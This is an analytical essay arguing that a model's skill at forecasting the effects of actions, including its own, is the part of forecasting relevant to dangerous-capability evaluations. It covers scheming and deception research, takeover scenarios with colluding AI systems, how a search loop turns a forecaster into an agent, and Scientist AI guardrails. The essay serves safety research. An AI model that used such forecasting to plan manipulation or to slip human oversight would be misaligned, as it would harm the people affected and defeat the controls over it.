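# Forecasting the consequences of one's own actions as a dangerous AI capability

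## What is a forecast conditional on one's own action?

A forecast conditional on one's own action is the probability of an outcome if the forecaster takes a stated step, such as "if I send this letter, there is a 55% chance they will settle". Most published forecasts are about events the forecaster can't affect, such as a weather service's forecast of rain. Researchers also mostly test AI models' forecasting with questions about public events that the model can't affect. One proposal in AI safety is to test how well a model predicts the results of its own actions, as part of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm if it or its user tried. The proposal rests on a distinction that statisticians drew long before language models existed, between what tends to accompany an action and what the action causes.

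Suppose a negotiator is handling a dispute for her company and has to decide whether to apologise to the other side. Her office has files on 1,000 similar disputes. Half were easy because the other side wanted to move on, and the other half were hard. Easy disputes settle 80% of the time without an apology and 85% of the time with one. Hard disputes settle 20% of the time without an apology and 25% of the time with one. Her predecessors apologised in 80% of the easy disputes and 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because apologising is more comfortable when the other side is already friendly.

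The simplest forecast about the new dispute is the probability that it will settle. This is a passive forecast, meaning that it doesn't refer to anything the forecaster does. If Y stands for "the dispute settles", the forecast is an estimate of P(Y). In the files, 525 of the 1,000 disputes settled, so a forecaster who knows only that the new dispute resembles the old ones should estimate P(Y) at 52.5%.

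### Past data and interventions

The files break down like this:

| Dispute | Apology | Number | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| Easy | No | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Hard | Yes | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Hard | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Of the 500 disputes with an apology, 365 (73%) settled, compared with 160 (32%) of the 500 without one. These figures are observational conditionals, which measure how often an outcome accompanies an action, or its absence, in past data. Statisticians write P(Y | X), where X is the action (here, the apology) and Y is the outcome (here, settlement). An outsider who hears that the company has apologised, and has no reason to think its habits have changed, should raise the forecast of settlement from 52.5% to 73%, because an apology is a sign that the dispute was an easy one.

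The negotiator has a different question, because she wants to know what the letter would do. One way to picture the answer is to take the decision away from the negotiators and let the office manager toss a coin for each dispute. Easy and hard disputes then get apologies equally often. With apologies, 55% settle; without them, 50% do. An action that someone sets from outside its usual causes, as the coin does here, is an intervention, and the notation for the resulting probability is P(Y | do(X)). The two calculations differ in one place only:

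P(Y | X) = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73

P(Y | do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55

Both lines use the settlement rates of 85% and 25%. The upper line weights them by the shares of easy and hard disputes among those that got an apology, and the lower line by the shares among all disputes. So the letter accounts for 5 of the 41 points between 73% and 32%. The other 36 come from the difficulty of the dispute, which affects both whether the office apologises and whether the other side settles. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder.

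An action-conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone, not necessarily the forecaster, carries out a stated action. A forecast used to make a decision has to estimate P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen, rather than P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X is observed. "If she apologises, what are the chances?" can mean either, and everyday English does little to distinguish them.

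The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes a system as a set of mechanisms, one for each variable. To intervene on a variable is to replace its mechanism with a constant and leave the other mechanisms alone. Confounding can not only exaggerate an effect but also make the better treatment look worse. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where each patient's age is represented by a number between 0 and 1, with patients spread evenly across that range. Physicians give treatment A to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone younger. Patients recover on A if their number is below 0.4, and on B if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. The records then show that nobody on A recovered and that 37.5% of the patients on B did. If the clinic gave everybody A, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave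 everybody B. A looks useless in the records because the physicians gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve this problem. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all systems, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. For example, a second negotiator's office might handle disputes that are all alike, where an apology actually raises the chance of settlement from 32% to 73%. If the negotiators there apologise half the time, and neither office records how hard a dispute was, the two offices' records will match however many they collect.

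The forecast requires something from outside the files, either an experiment, such as the coin toss, or knowledge of the causal structure. If the first office recorded the difficulty of each dispute, and difficulty was the only thing that influenced both the apologies and the settlements, the lower calculation above gives the right answer without an experiment. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, uses the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot work this out from past sales alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways that the sales data do not show.

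### Resolution, Brier scores and calibration

Resolving a forecast means establishing what happened so that someone can score it. To resolve the passive forecast, the office defines in advance what counts as settling, such as a signed agreement within 90 days, and then waits.

A conditional forecast can't be resolved if its condition fails. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, handle this by refunding the buyer. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a contract that costs $0.12. The buyer gets the $0.12 back if the condition fails; otherwise the contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Even a perfect market of this kind yields only the observational conditional. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight gives the lighthearted example that investors would give a person better odds of being charming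 and good-looking if that person reads his blog, even though reading it isn't the cause. To resolve a forecast of an intervention, somebody has to set the action rather than wait for it to occur.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and those outcomes. Lower is better. Suppose the negotiator gives 80% to each of five disputes and four of them settle. Each of the four costs her (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the fifth costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.16. Had she said 100% every time she would have scored 0.20, and 50% every time would have brought 0.25. Her forecasts were also well calibrated, which means that events happened about as often as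 she said they would: four out of five, where she had said 80%. (Five disputes are of course too few to establish this.)

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gap between forecast and outcome for rain to the one for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42. Brier wanted a method that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or game the score, and his does this, at least where the forecaster cannot affect the event. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score on the modern scale is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. A rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe is called a proper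 scoring rule.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one dispute from another. Someone who says 52.5% for every one of the 1,000 old disputes is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.249. Someone who knows the table and says 85%, 80%, 25% or 20%, depending on the dispute, is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.150.

A forecaster's calibration also depends on which cases they face. A forecast of 73% for every dispute with an apology is exactly calibrated on the files. Once the coin decides who gets an apology, only 55% of the disputes with one settle, so the same forecast is 18 points too high. This error raises the expected Brier score only from 0.248 to 0.280, and in every dispute that settles, the 73% forecast scores better than a 55% forecast. Ignoring the effect of the apology makes even less difference to the score. A forecaster who says 52.5%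 with or without an apology does worse on average by only about 0.0006 than one who gives the exact 55% and 50%. A respectable Brier score on action-conditional forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone knows what the action adds, at least when the effect is this small.

### When the forecaster is also the actor

An own-action forecast is an action-conditional forecast about the forecaster's own action. The negotiator's forecast is "if I send the letter, 55%; if I don't, 50%". Once she has met the other side and knows that the dispute is hard, the figures are 25% and 20%. A consultant who had the same information and the same expectations about how she would carry out the plan would give the same figures. An own-action forecast is therefore not a new kind of quantity, but the negotiator's position differs from the consultant's in several ways.

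First, she chooses the action, so it would be a mistake for her to treat her choice as evidence about the dispute. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this mistake in models that learn from recordings of an expert and then have to act themselves. In one example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model that learns from the recordings correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens holds the prize. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. If it picks at random and treats its own pick as it would the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, when the correct probability is one half. The paper calls this a self-delusion, and the remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions and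 only observations of the world as evidence.

The same mistake raises the negotiator's forecast of settlement from 55% to 73%. Before she decides, she has no idea whether her dispute is easy, so she gives that a 50% chance. She decides to apologise, remembers that 80% of the apologies in the files were made in easy disputes, and raises the 50% to 80%. Her forecast of settlement rises as a result, although she has learned nothing about the other side. If she already knows how hard the dispute is, the mistake doesn't affect her forecast, because her choice gives her no further evidence about that. Likewise, Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on the model's action and intervening give the same prediction when the model can observe where the prize is.

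Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can assign a probability to their own action while they are still deciding what to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that they cannot, and Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) that they can. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), think the disagreement is partly about words. Own-action forecasts can mostly be made without settling it. To make a passive forecast of her own dispute, the negotiator would need the probability that she will apologise, because the forecast falls between 50% and 55% depending on that probability. She can give the two conditional figures without it.

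She can also influence the outcome after making her forecast. A meteorologist who forecasts an 80% chance of rain cannot then make it rain, and the classical theory of scoring assumes that forecasters have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper that lists this assumption explicitly. The negotiator, however, can follow the letter with a friendly phone call, or stall until the 90 days run out. "If I send an apology" therefore doesn't fully describe what she is forecasting. A usable question would have to specify what she does afterwards, for instance that she sends this text on Monday and then negotiates as she normally would.

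The forecast itself may also change what she does. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 infections, which prompts a government to impose social distancing, and the predicted infections then don't occur. A pair of conditional forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, can be right whatever the government does. Scoring such a pair still takes care, because the forecasts influence what the government does, and only the forecast for the action it takes can be checked.

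Finally, she will never see what the other action would have done. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" that nobody can observe the same unit, such as a patient or a dispute, both with and without a treatment. If she sends the letter and the other side signs, her 55% forecast resolves, but her 50% forecast for keeping quiet never will. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, give this as the reason that forecasting benchmarks based on real events cannot ordinarily score forecasts about interventions. They use a computer game instead, where they can copy a saved position and play on from both copies.

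Outside a simulation, one can only use the statistical approach Holland describes, which estimates the average effect over many cases rather than the effect in a single case. A precise estimate requires a large number of cases. If the office tossed its coin for 1,000 new disputes, the measured difference between sending a letter and not sending one would have a standard error of about 3 points, when the true effect is 5 points.

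## Why would this ability be the dangerous part of forecasting?

The argument for testing action-conditional forecasts, rather than forecasts of world events, has four steps:

1. To do harm through strategy, someone has to choose among several possible actions.
2. To choose well, they need estimates of what each action would cause.
3. Knowing what will happen anyway doesn't give them those estimates.
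4. A test for strategic danger should therefore measure action-conditional forecasts.

Harm through strategy means harm that depends on choosing actions well when other people will react to them, as in fraud, blackmail or a seizure of power. The argument doesn't cover every danger from AI. For example, a model that gives a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon can do great harm without forecasting anything.

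Suppose a business owner wants to stop a parliament from passing a law, and doesn't mind using dishonest methods. He could leak an embarrassing document about the minister who sponsors the law, or secretly pay for protests. Either might win over the undecided members, or annoy them into voting for the law. The table shows the chance that the law passes in two imaginary parliaments:

| Action | First parliament | Second parliament |
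|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Leak the document | 45% | 70% |
| Pay for protests | 70% | 45% |

As long as nobody expects the owner to interfere, the passive forecast equals the figure for doing nothing, so a perfect passive forecaster would give 60% in both parliaments. If the owner knows only that figure and tosses a coin between the leak and the protests, he lowers the chance of passage by 2.5 points on average, whereas knowing the whole column for his parliament lets him lower it by 15 points.

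The owner might ask a model for these figures and then act himself, or he might tell an AI agent to stop the law and let it decide how. The model forecasts the consequences of its own actions only in the second case. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that dangerous-capability evaluations cover both. The four steps therefore support testing action-conditional forecasts, whoever would take the action. A model's forecasts about its own actions matter most when it works as an agent with little supervision.

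### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six skills that could make an AI system very powerful, including hacking, social manipulation and strategizing. Strategizing combines planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysis in pursuit of a distant goal. Bostrom didn't separate forecasts of events from forecasts of what an action would cause.

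The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer to that distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). One property he worries about is strategic awareness, which an AI system has if the models it plans with represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world with reasonable accuracy. Strategic awareness is knowledge of the effects of actions, and a system could know a great deal about next year's elections without having it.

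*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, three of which bear on forecasting. One of these is political strategy, the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence, even where many parties are involved. The paper's example is a model that can "score highly in forecasting competitions" on world affairs or political negotiations. The definition is about planning, but forecasting competitions mostly test passive forecasts.

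Long-horizon planning, in the same list, means making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong, without relying heavily on trial and error. An agent that can't rely on trial and error has to predict, in some form, what its steps will do. The entry on deception is the most explicit of the three about forecasting. It lists the skill of making "accurate predictions about the effect of a lie on a human", and a model that uses this skill to tell a lie is forecasting the effect of its own action.

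Later work on deceptive AI also ties strategy to expected consequences. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires a model to choose actions by their expected consequences and to represent what other people believe and how those beliefs might change. *AI Deception* (2025) defines strategic reasoning as planning over several steps, anticipating future states and deliberately choosing actions, and adds that such reasoning lets a model predict how people will react to a false story. Both papers support the claim that a strategist needs to know what each action would cause, but their accounts are conceptual and don't establish that a model which forecasts these effects better will also deceive better.

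An appendix to the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists model capabilities that could be sources of "systemic" risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. The seventh is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the Code, but they may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

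That wording doesn't distinguish one kind of forecast from another. The list is also broad enough to include using tools and processing images and audio, so a capability can appear on it without being dangerous in itself. Developers who sign the Code must consider the list when they identify the risks a model might pose. They must also always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Forecasting isn't one of the four, although it could contribute to any of them.

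### ForecastBench as a measure of political strategy

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two AI-risk organisations, run TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how far AI is from being able to take over. Their announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, starts from the nine capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' list. The site assigns an existing benchmark to each capability it tracks. For political strategy, its *Benchmarks* page uses ForecastBench, a test of passive forecasts.

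The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, collects new questions every day from nine sources so that models can't have seen the answers in training (*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, 2024). According to Epoch AI, its "market" questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases of share prices, economic statistics and similar figures. A model can do well on both kinds of question without knowing how to influence politicians.

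In April 2026 the best political-strategy score on TakeOverBench was 23%, from a version of GPT-5 that received the crowd's forecast along with the question. Access to that forecast makes the score even harder to interpret as a measure of strategy. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Most of these entrants would have scored better on market questions by copying the price, which requires no understanding of politics.

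TakeOverBench acknowledges that some of its scores may not perfectly reflect the dangerous capability being measured. For long-horizon planning, it uses a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR that measures how long a task a model can complete, which at least requires the model to act. One of its takeover scenarios, in which AI systems in powerful positions collude, combines long-horizon planning with political strategy and situational awareness. Those systems would need to predict how officials and other AI systems would respond to them, which is a different task from predicting an election result as an outside observer.

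The choice of benchmark matters more now that AI systems score so well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A test of whether the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave little reason to reject equality. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

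The human side of this comparison has a serious weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it extrapolates from them statistically to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

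A more direct comparison also shows a small gap. The forecasting platform Metaculus put ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of that size or larger would be very common (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Humans still took the top four individual places, though.

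If a regulator took superforecaster-level accuracy on ForecastBench as a sign of dangerous political skill, several systems would probably already qualify as dangerous. Many of their uses are ordinary. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes hedge funds as the quickest buyers. It also reports that a start-up called Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated and has worked for the British government.

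Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from another company, FutureSearch, about a new project to end colds and other respiratory infections. The system gave a 7% chance that such infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing, among other reasons, the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. A forecast like this could help a donor decide whether to fund the project. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, off their list of dangerous capabilities. There is now a good case for leaving passive forecasting off too.

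Testing models on action-conditional questions (what would happen if someone took a given action) would still flag useful tools, such as one that helps a health ministry predict the effects of a vaccination campaign. But it would measure an ability that a strategist needs and that a model may lack even if it forecasts world events well.

### How passive forecasts help an attacker

A passive forecast, which predicts what will happen anyway, can help someone estimate what an action would cause if they already know how the action works. A weather forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella because they already know what umbrellas do. Passive forecasts can help people decide whether to commit some crimes in the same way.

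Take a burglar who is choosing between Saturday and Tuesday. He expects to succeed 95% of the time if the house is empty and 10% of the time if someone is at home. A passive forecast gives a 90% chance that the house will be empty on Saturday and a 20% chance for Tuesday. His chances of success are then:

Saturday: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

Tuesday: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27

The passive forecast accounts for the whole difference between 86.5% and 27%. In general, if an action a doesn't affect the circumstances e in which it takes place, then

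P(success | do(a)) = Σ P(e) × P(success | do(a), e)

where the sum runs over all the possible circumstances. P(e) is a passive forecast, and the other factor is knowledge of what the action does in each case. The burglar needs both, but he already has the second one and the forecast is the hard part. For the business owner who wants to stop the law it is the other way round, since nobody has told him how the undecided members would react to a leak.

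Passive forecasts are most useful to an attacker when the effects of the action are obvious and the hard part is timing. Someone planning to attack a power grid would want to know which week will be coldest, and a criminal group would want to know whether the police are about to raid it. States also try to anticipate each other's moves. The Straits Times reports that experts worry about what could happen if Russia or China built better forecasting systems than other countries.

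Prediction markets are an even simpler case. A small buyer's chance of winning is just the probability of the event. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of the developers behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. The Preseen developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user could earn. But an AI agent that could make money this way could pay for computing power or for people's help without first having to persuade or deceive anyone.

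There may be a limit to how much better passive forecasts can get, because some events are unpredictable even for a perfect forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates this limit. If an event will happen but a market dominated by skilled humans puts it at 50%, the best possible AI would on average say between 54% and 62%. These figures rest on analogies with sports, chess and elite forecasting teams, and the author offers them as anchors for a guess. Even if the figures are right, they apply only to events the forecaster doesn't influence. The owner who leaks the document in the first parliament changes the probability itself by 15 points, even if the final vote remains hard to predict.

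Action-conditional forecasts also do little harm without the means to act on them. The owner can't leak a document he doesn't have. The EU Code treats access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight, as sources of risk separate from a model's capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, though they point out that a user or hired workers can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post about which AI agents deserve most concern, counts predicting people and groups as only one part of strategic skill, alongside social skills such as persuasion. A high score on action-conditional forecasts would therefore be a reason to check what else a model can do and what it has access to, but wouldn't be enough on its own to call the model dangerous.

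### From the argument to a test

An agent can sometimes choose well without being able to predict what any of its options would cause, because it has learned from experience which kinds of action tend to work. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) compares its judgment model, Jev, to such an agent. In the full system, ordinary program code predicts the consequences of each option, and Jev only evaluates them. An agent like Jev on its own might choose well in familiar situations and still fail a forecasting test. Conversely, a model that can forecast the effects of any action it is given may still miss the best action unless something searches for it.

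Supporters of action-conditional tests can cite a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Evaluators often test for simpler "precursor" abilities, hoping for early warning of dangerous ones. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that a small set of such tests poorly predicted how models did on tests of scheming itself. It recommends measuring the capability of interest directly wherever possible. By that standard, ForecastBench is a poor way to measure a model's skill at political strategy.

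But action-conditional forecasts are also a precursor. If the worry is that an agent could talk an official into something, the most direct test is to have it try on a volunteer or a simulated official and count how often it succeeds. The four steps show why action-conditional forecasts are a better measure than passive ones, but not that they are better than letting the agent act. A forecasting test would need some further advantage, such as covering actions too harmful to try.

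Nobody seems to have developed the full argument into a detailed proposal for a dangerous-capability test. Shevlane and colleagues come closest. They don't specify a test, but one could turn their entry on deception directly into one by asking a model how a person will respond to a particular lie, then checking its prediction. The EU Code includes forecasting among the possible sources of risk it asks developers to consider, but doesn't prescribe a test for it, and it is unclear whether any developer's own safety framework includes one.

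Researchers have built tests of how well models forecast the effects of interventions, but these weren't designed to measure danger. Lee and colleagues, who use copies of a saved game, want to measure forecasting in a controlled setting. *CivWorldBench* (2026) uses the same strategy game, Freeciv, with between 3 and 10 computer-run civilisations in each world. The model receives the history of the game and each civilisation's current policy, such as whether it is preparing for war. It then forecasts the future state of the world and estimates things it can't see, including the civilisations' attitudes to one another. The benchmark gives the model no goal, because it evaluates "prediction rather than control". A danger test would have to give the model a side to play and ask it to forecast what its own moves would achieve.

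## Does a search over possible actions turn any forecaster into a planner?

A forecaster that only answers questions doesn't choose anything, but a short program can turn its answers into choices:

1. Describe the current situation and give each possible outcome a value.
2. List some actions.
3. For each action, ask the forecaster how likely each outcome is if someone takes that action.
4. Multiply each probability by the value of the outcome and add up the results. This is the action's expected value.
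5. Take the action with the highest expected value, see what happens, and start again.

In symbols, the program looks for the action a with the highest

V(a) = Σ P(y | do(a)) × U(y)

where the sum runs over the outcomes y, and U(y) is the value of y to whoever runs the program. The forecaster supplies only the probabilities. A doctor choosing a treatment and a blackmailer choosing a threat could run the same program with different values and a different list of actions.

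When a plan has several steps, the program works backwards from the last one. Suppose the negotiator has two moves left before a deadline. She can first apologise or threaten to sue, which will leave the other side either friendly or hostile. She can then make a modest offer or a generous one. A settlement on modest terms is worth 100 to her company, a settlement on generous terms is worth 60, and no settlement is worth nothing. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the other side will be friendly after an apology and a 30% chance after a threat. It also gives four forecasts for the second move:

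| Other side | Offer | Chance of settling | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Modest | 50% | 50 |
| Friendly | Generous | 90% | 54 |
| Hostile | Modest | 30% | 30 |
| Hostile | Generous | 40% | 24 |

She should be generous if they are friendly and modest if they are hostile, so a friendly opponent is worth 54 to her and a hostile one 30. The first move then comes down to

V(apologise) = 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 30 = 44.4

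V(threaten) = 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 30 = 37.2

The program used six forecasts, none of which was a plan, to produce a plan with a contingency. Under that plan, she apologises, waits for the reaction and then chooses the offer that suits it.

The construction doesn't work with every forecaster. Passive forecasts would give every action the same expected value, so the program needs action-conditional ones.

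### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this program by email. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a very capable AI that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the outcome of every possible action, score the outcomes against the user's goal and display the best action. He later called this a "tool AI". In his sketch of the code, only the prediction function had to exceed what humans and computers could do at the time.

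Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the system for the data packets to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". His doubt was that a program that can only send packets might achieve less than an able-bodied human with plenty of money.

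The two men disagreed less about the search than this suggests. Karnofsky's tool carries out the first four steps of the program above and then reports the best action, whereas an agent would take it. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a human using it to take control of the world than about a master program.

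Karnofsky and Tallinn's real disagreement was about how people would behave. Karnofsky expected developers to leave the last step to humans until they were very confident that it was safe to let the AI do it. Tallinn thought there was probably less than a 1% chance that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind with no side effects and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous one.

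In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern agrees with Tallinn and gives two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a human check takes up half the time needed for each decision, then even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, so competition pushes people to remove the check. Users also want a task done more than they want good advice on how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, later made the similar point that AI companies try to make their models agentic because it makes business sense.

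Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose what to find out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in those records. A model that learns only from records of experts also can't learn what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them.

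This second argument counts against the view that search alone is enough. If Gwern is right, a forecaster trained only on fixed records will give poor answers about unusual actions, and a program that relies on those answers will plan badly. One can also accept his economic argument and still think that most of an agent's ability comes from predictive training, with only a small amount of search added.

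Two shorter posts describe what could follow once people have a good forecaster. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of the planner's resources, which include the AI itself. Unless someone removes "let the AI act on its own" from the list of actions, the search may well recommend it. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tool-like planners aren't an existential threat by themselves but would speed things up once agents arrive. It also considers slowing down work on such planners and speeding up work on agents, so that influential agents appear before the forecasts available to them get too good.

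### Searching on predictions of what a camera will show

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a predictor that forecasts what a set of cameras and other sensors will show. Suppose a program uses it to search for the action that leads to the most happy people. The predictor only forecasts how many happy people will appear on camera, so the program could easily choose an action that makes people look happy on camera without making them happy. The program would be a working planner with the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues still think that someone who ignored this problem might be able to build a general AI by training a model to take actions whose predicted futures a predicted human would approve of.

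They would rather get useful work out of a predictor without searching over actions. The user describes an observation, such as the start of an excellent research paper, and the model predicts the rest. They tried this on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The continuation they print doesn't contain one, so the example shows that the framing changes what the model attempts but gives little evidence about how good the result would be.

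Conditioning a predictor on a desired result can replace the search, because the predictor has to fill in whatever led to that result. But it will fill in the most likely route, which the user may be unable or unwilling to take. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about cases where the most likely author of an extraordinary piece of research is a dangerous AI, since the model would then predict what that AI would write.

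### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful forecaster that isn't an agent. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is reasonable to train increasingly agentic AI without understanding the possible catastrophes. He founded LawZero, which is working on an alternative called Scientist AI. A 2025 paper proposed Scientist AI, and UNU's *Beyond AGI* summarises that paper as a plan for AI that understands the world rather than acting in it.

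In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. They hope to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that enough intelligence can lead trivially to the other two. A search program is one way this could happen, since its table of values supplies a goal and an internet connection supplies the means to act.

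*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the design. The design's central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with an ordinary language model, which initially learns to predict the next words in a text. The training data would record most texts as claims that somebody made. For example, a blog post saying that a drug works would be recorded as the fact that its author said so, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the drug works.

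The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Otherwise, the Predictor might learn to give answers that steer the world instead of describing it. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including the release of its own answers, which Bengio and colleagues treat as an intervention. It therefore makes what this report calls own-action forecasts. A high score for such forecasts can't be a sign of danger in itself, because this safety proposal depends on them.

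A separate program, called the scaffold, controls how the answers are used and includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, an increase of about 1.12. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

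Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would still cause too much harm behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how well they fit the training target. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them in a real system.

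The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which a Predictor is unlikely to make by chance. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards such errors. But a user who adds a search over actions supplies what training leaves out, a score for how much each action advances a harmful goal. That search would work better if the Predictor were perfectly honest.

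Bengio and colleagues answer this worry only partly. They would put any agency the system needs into explicit code that people can audit, and have the guardrail check the actions that code proposes. *AI Safety (2026)* gives the example of a scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch, while the Predictor acts as a supervisor and forecasts the likely consequences. The paper also calls for independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor.

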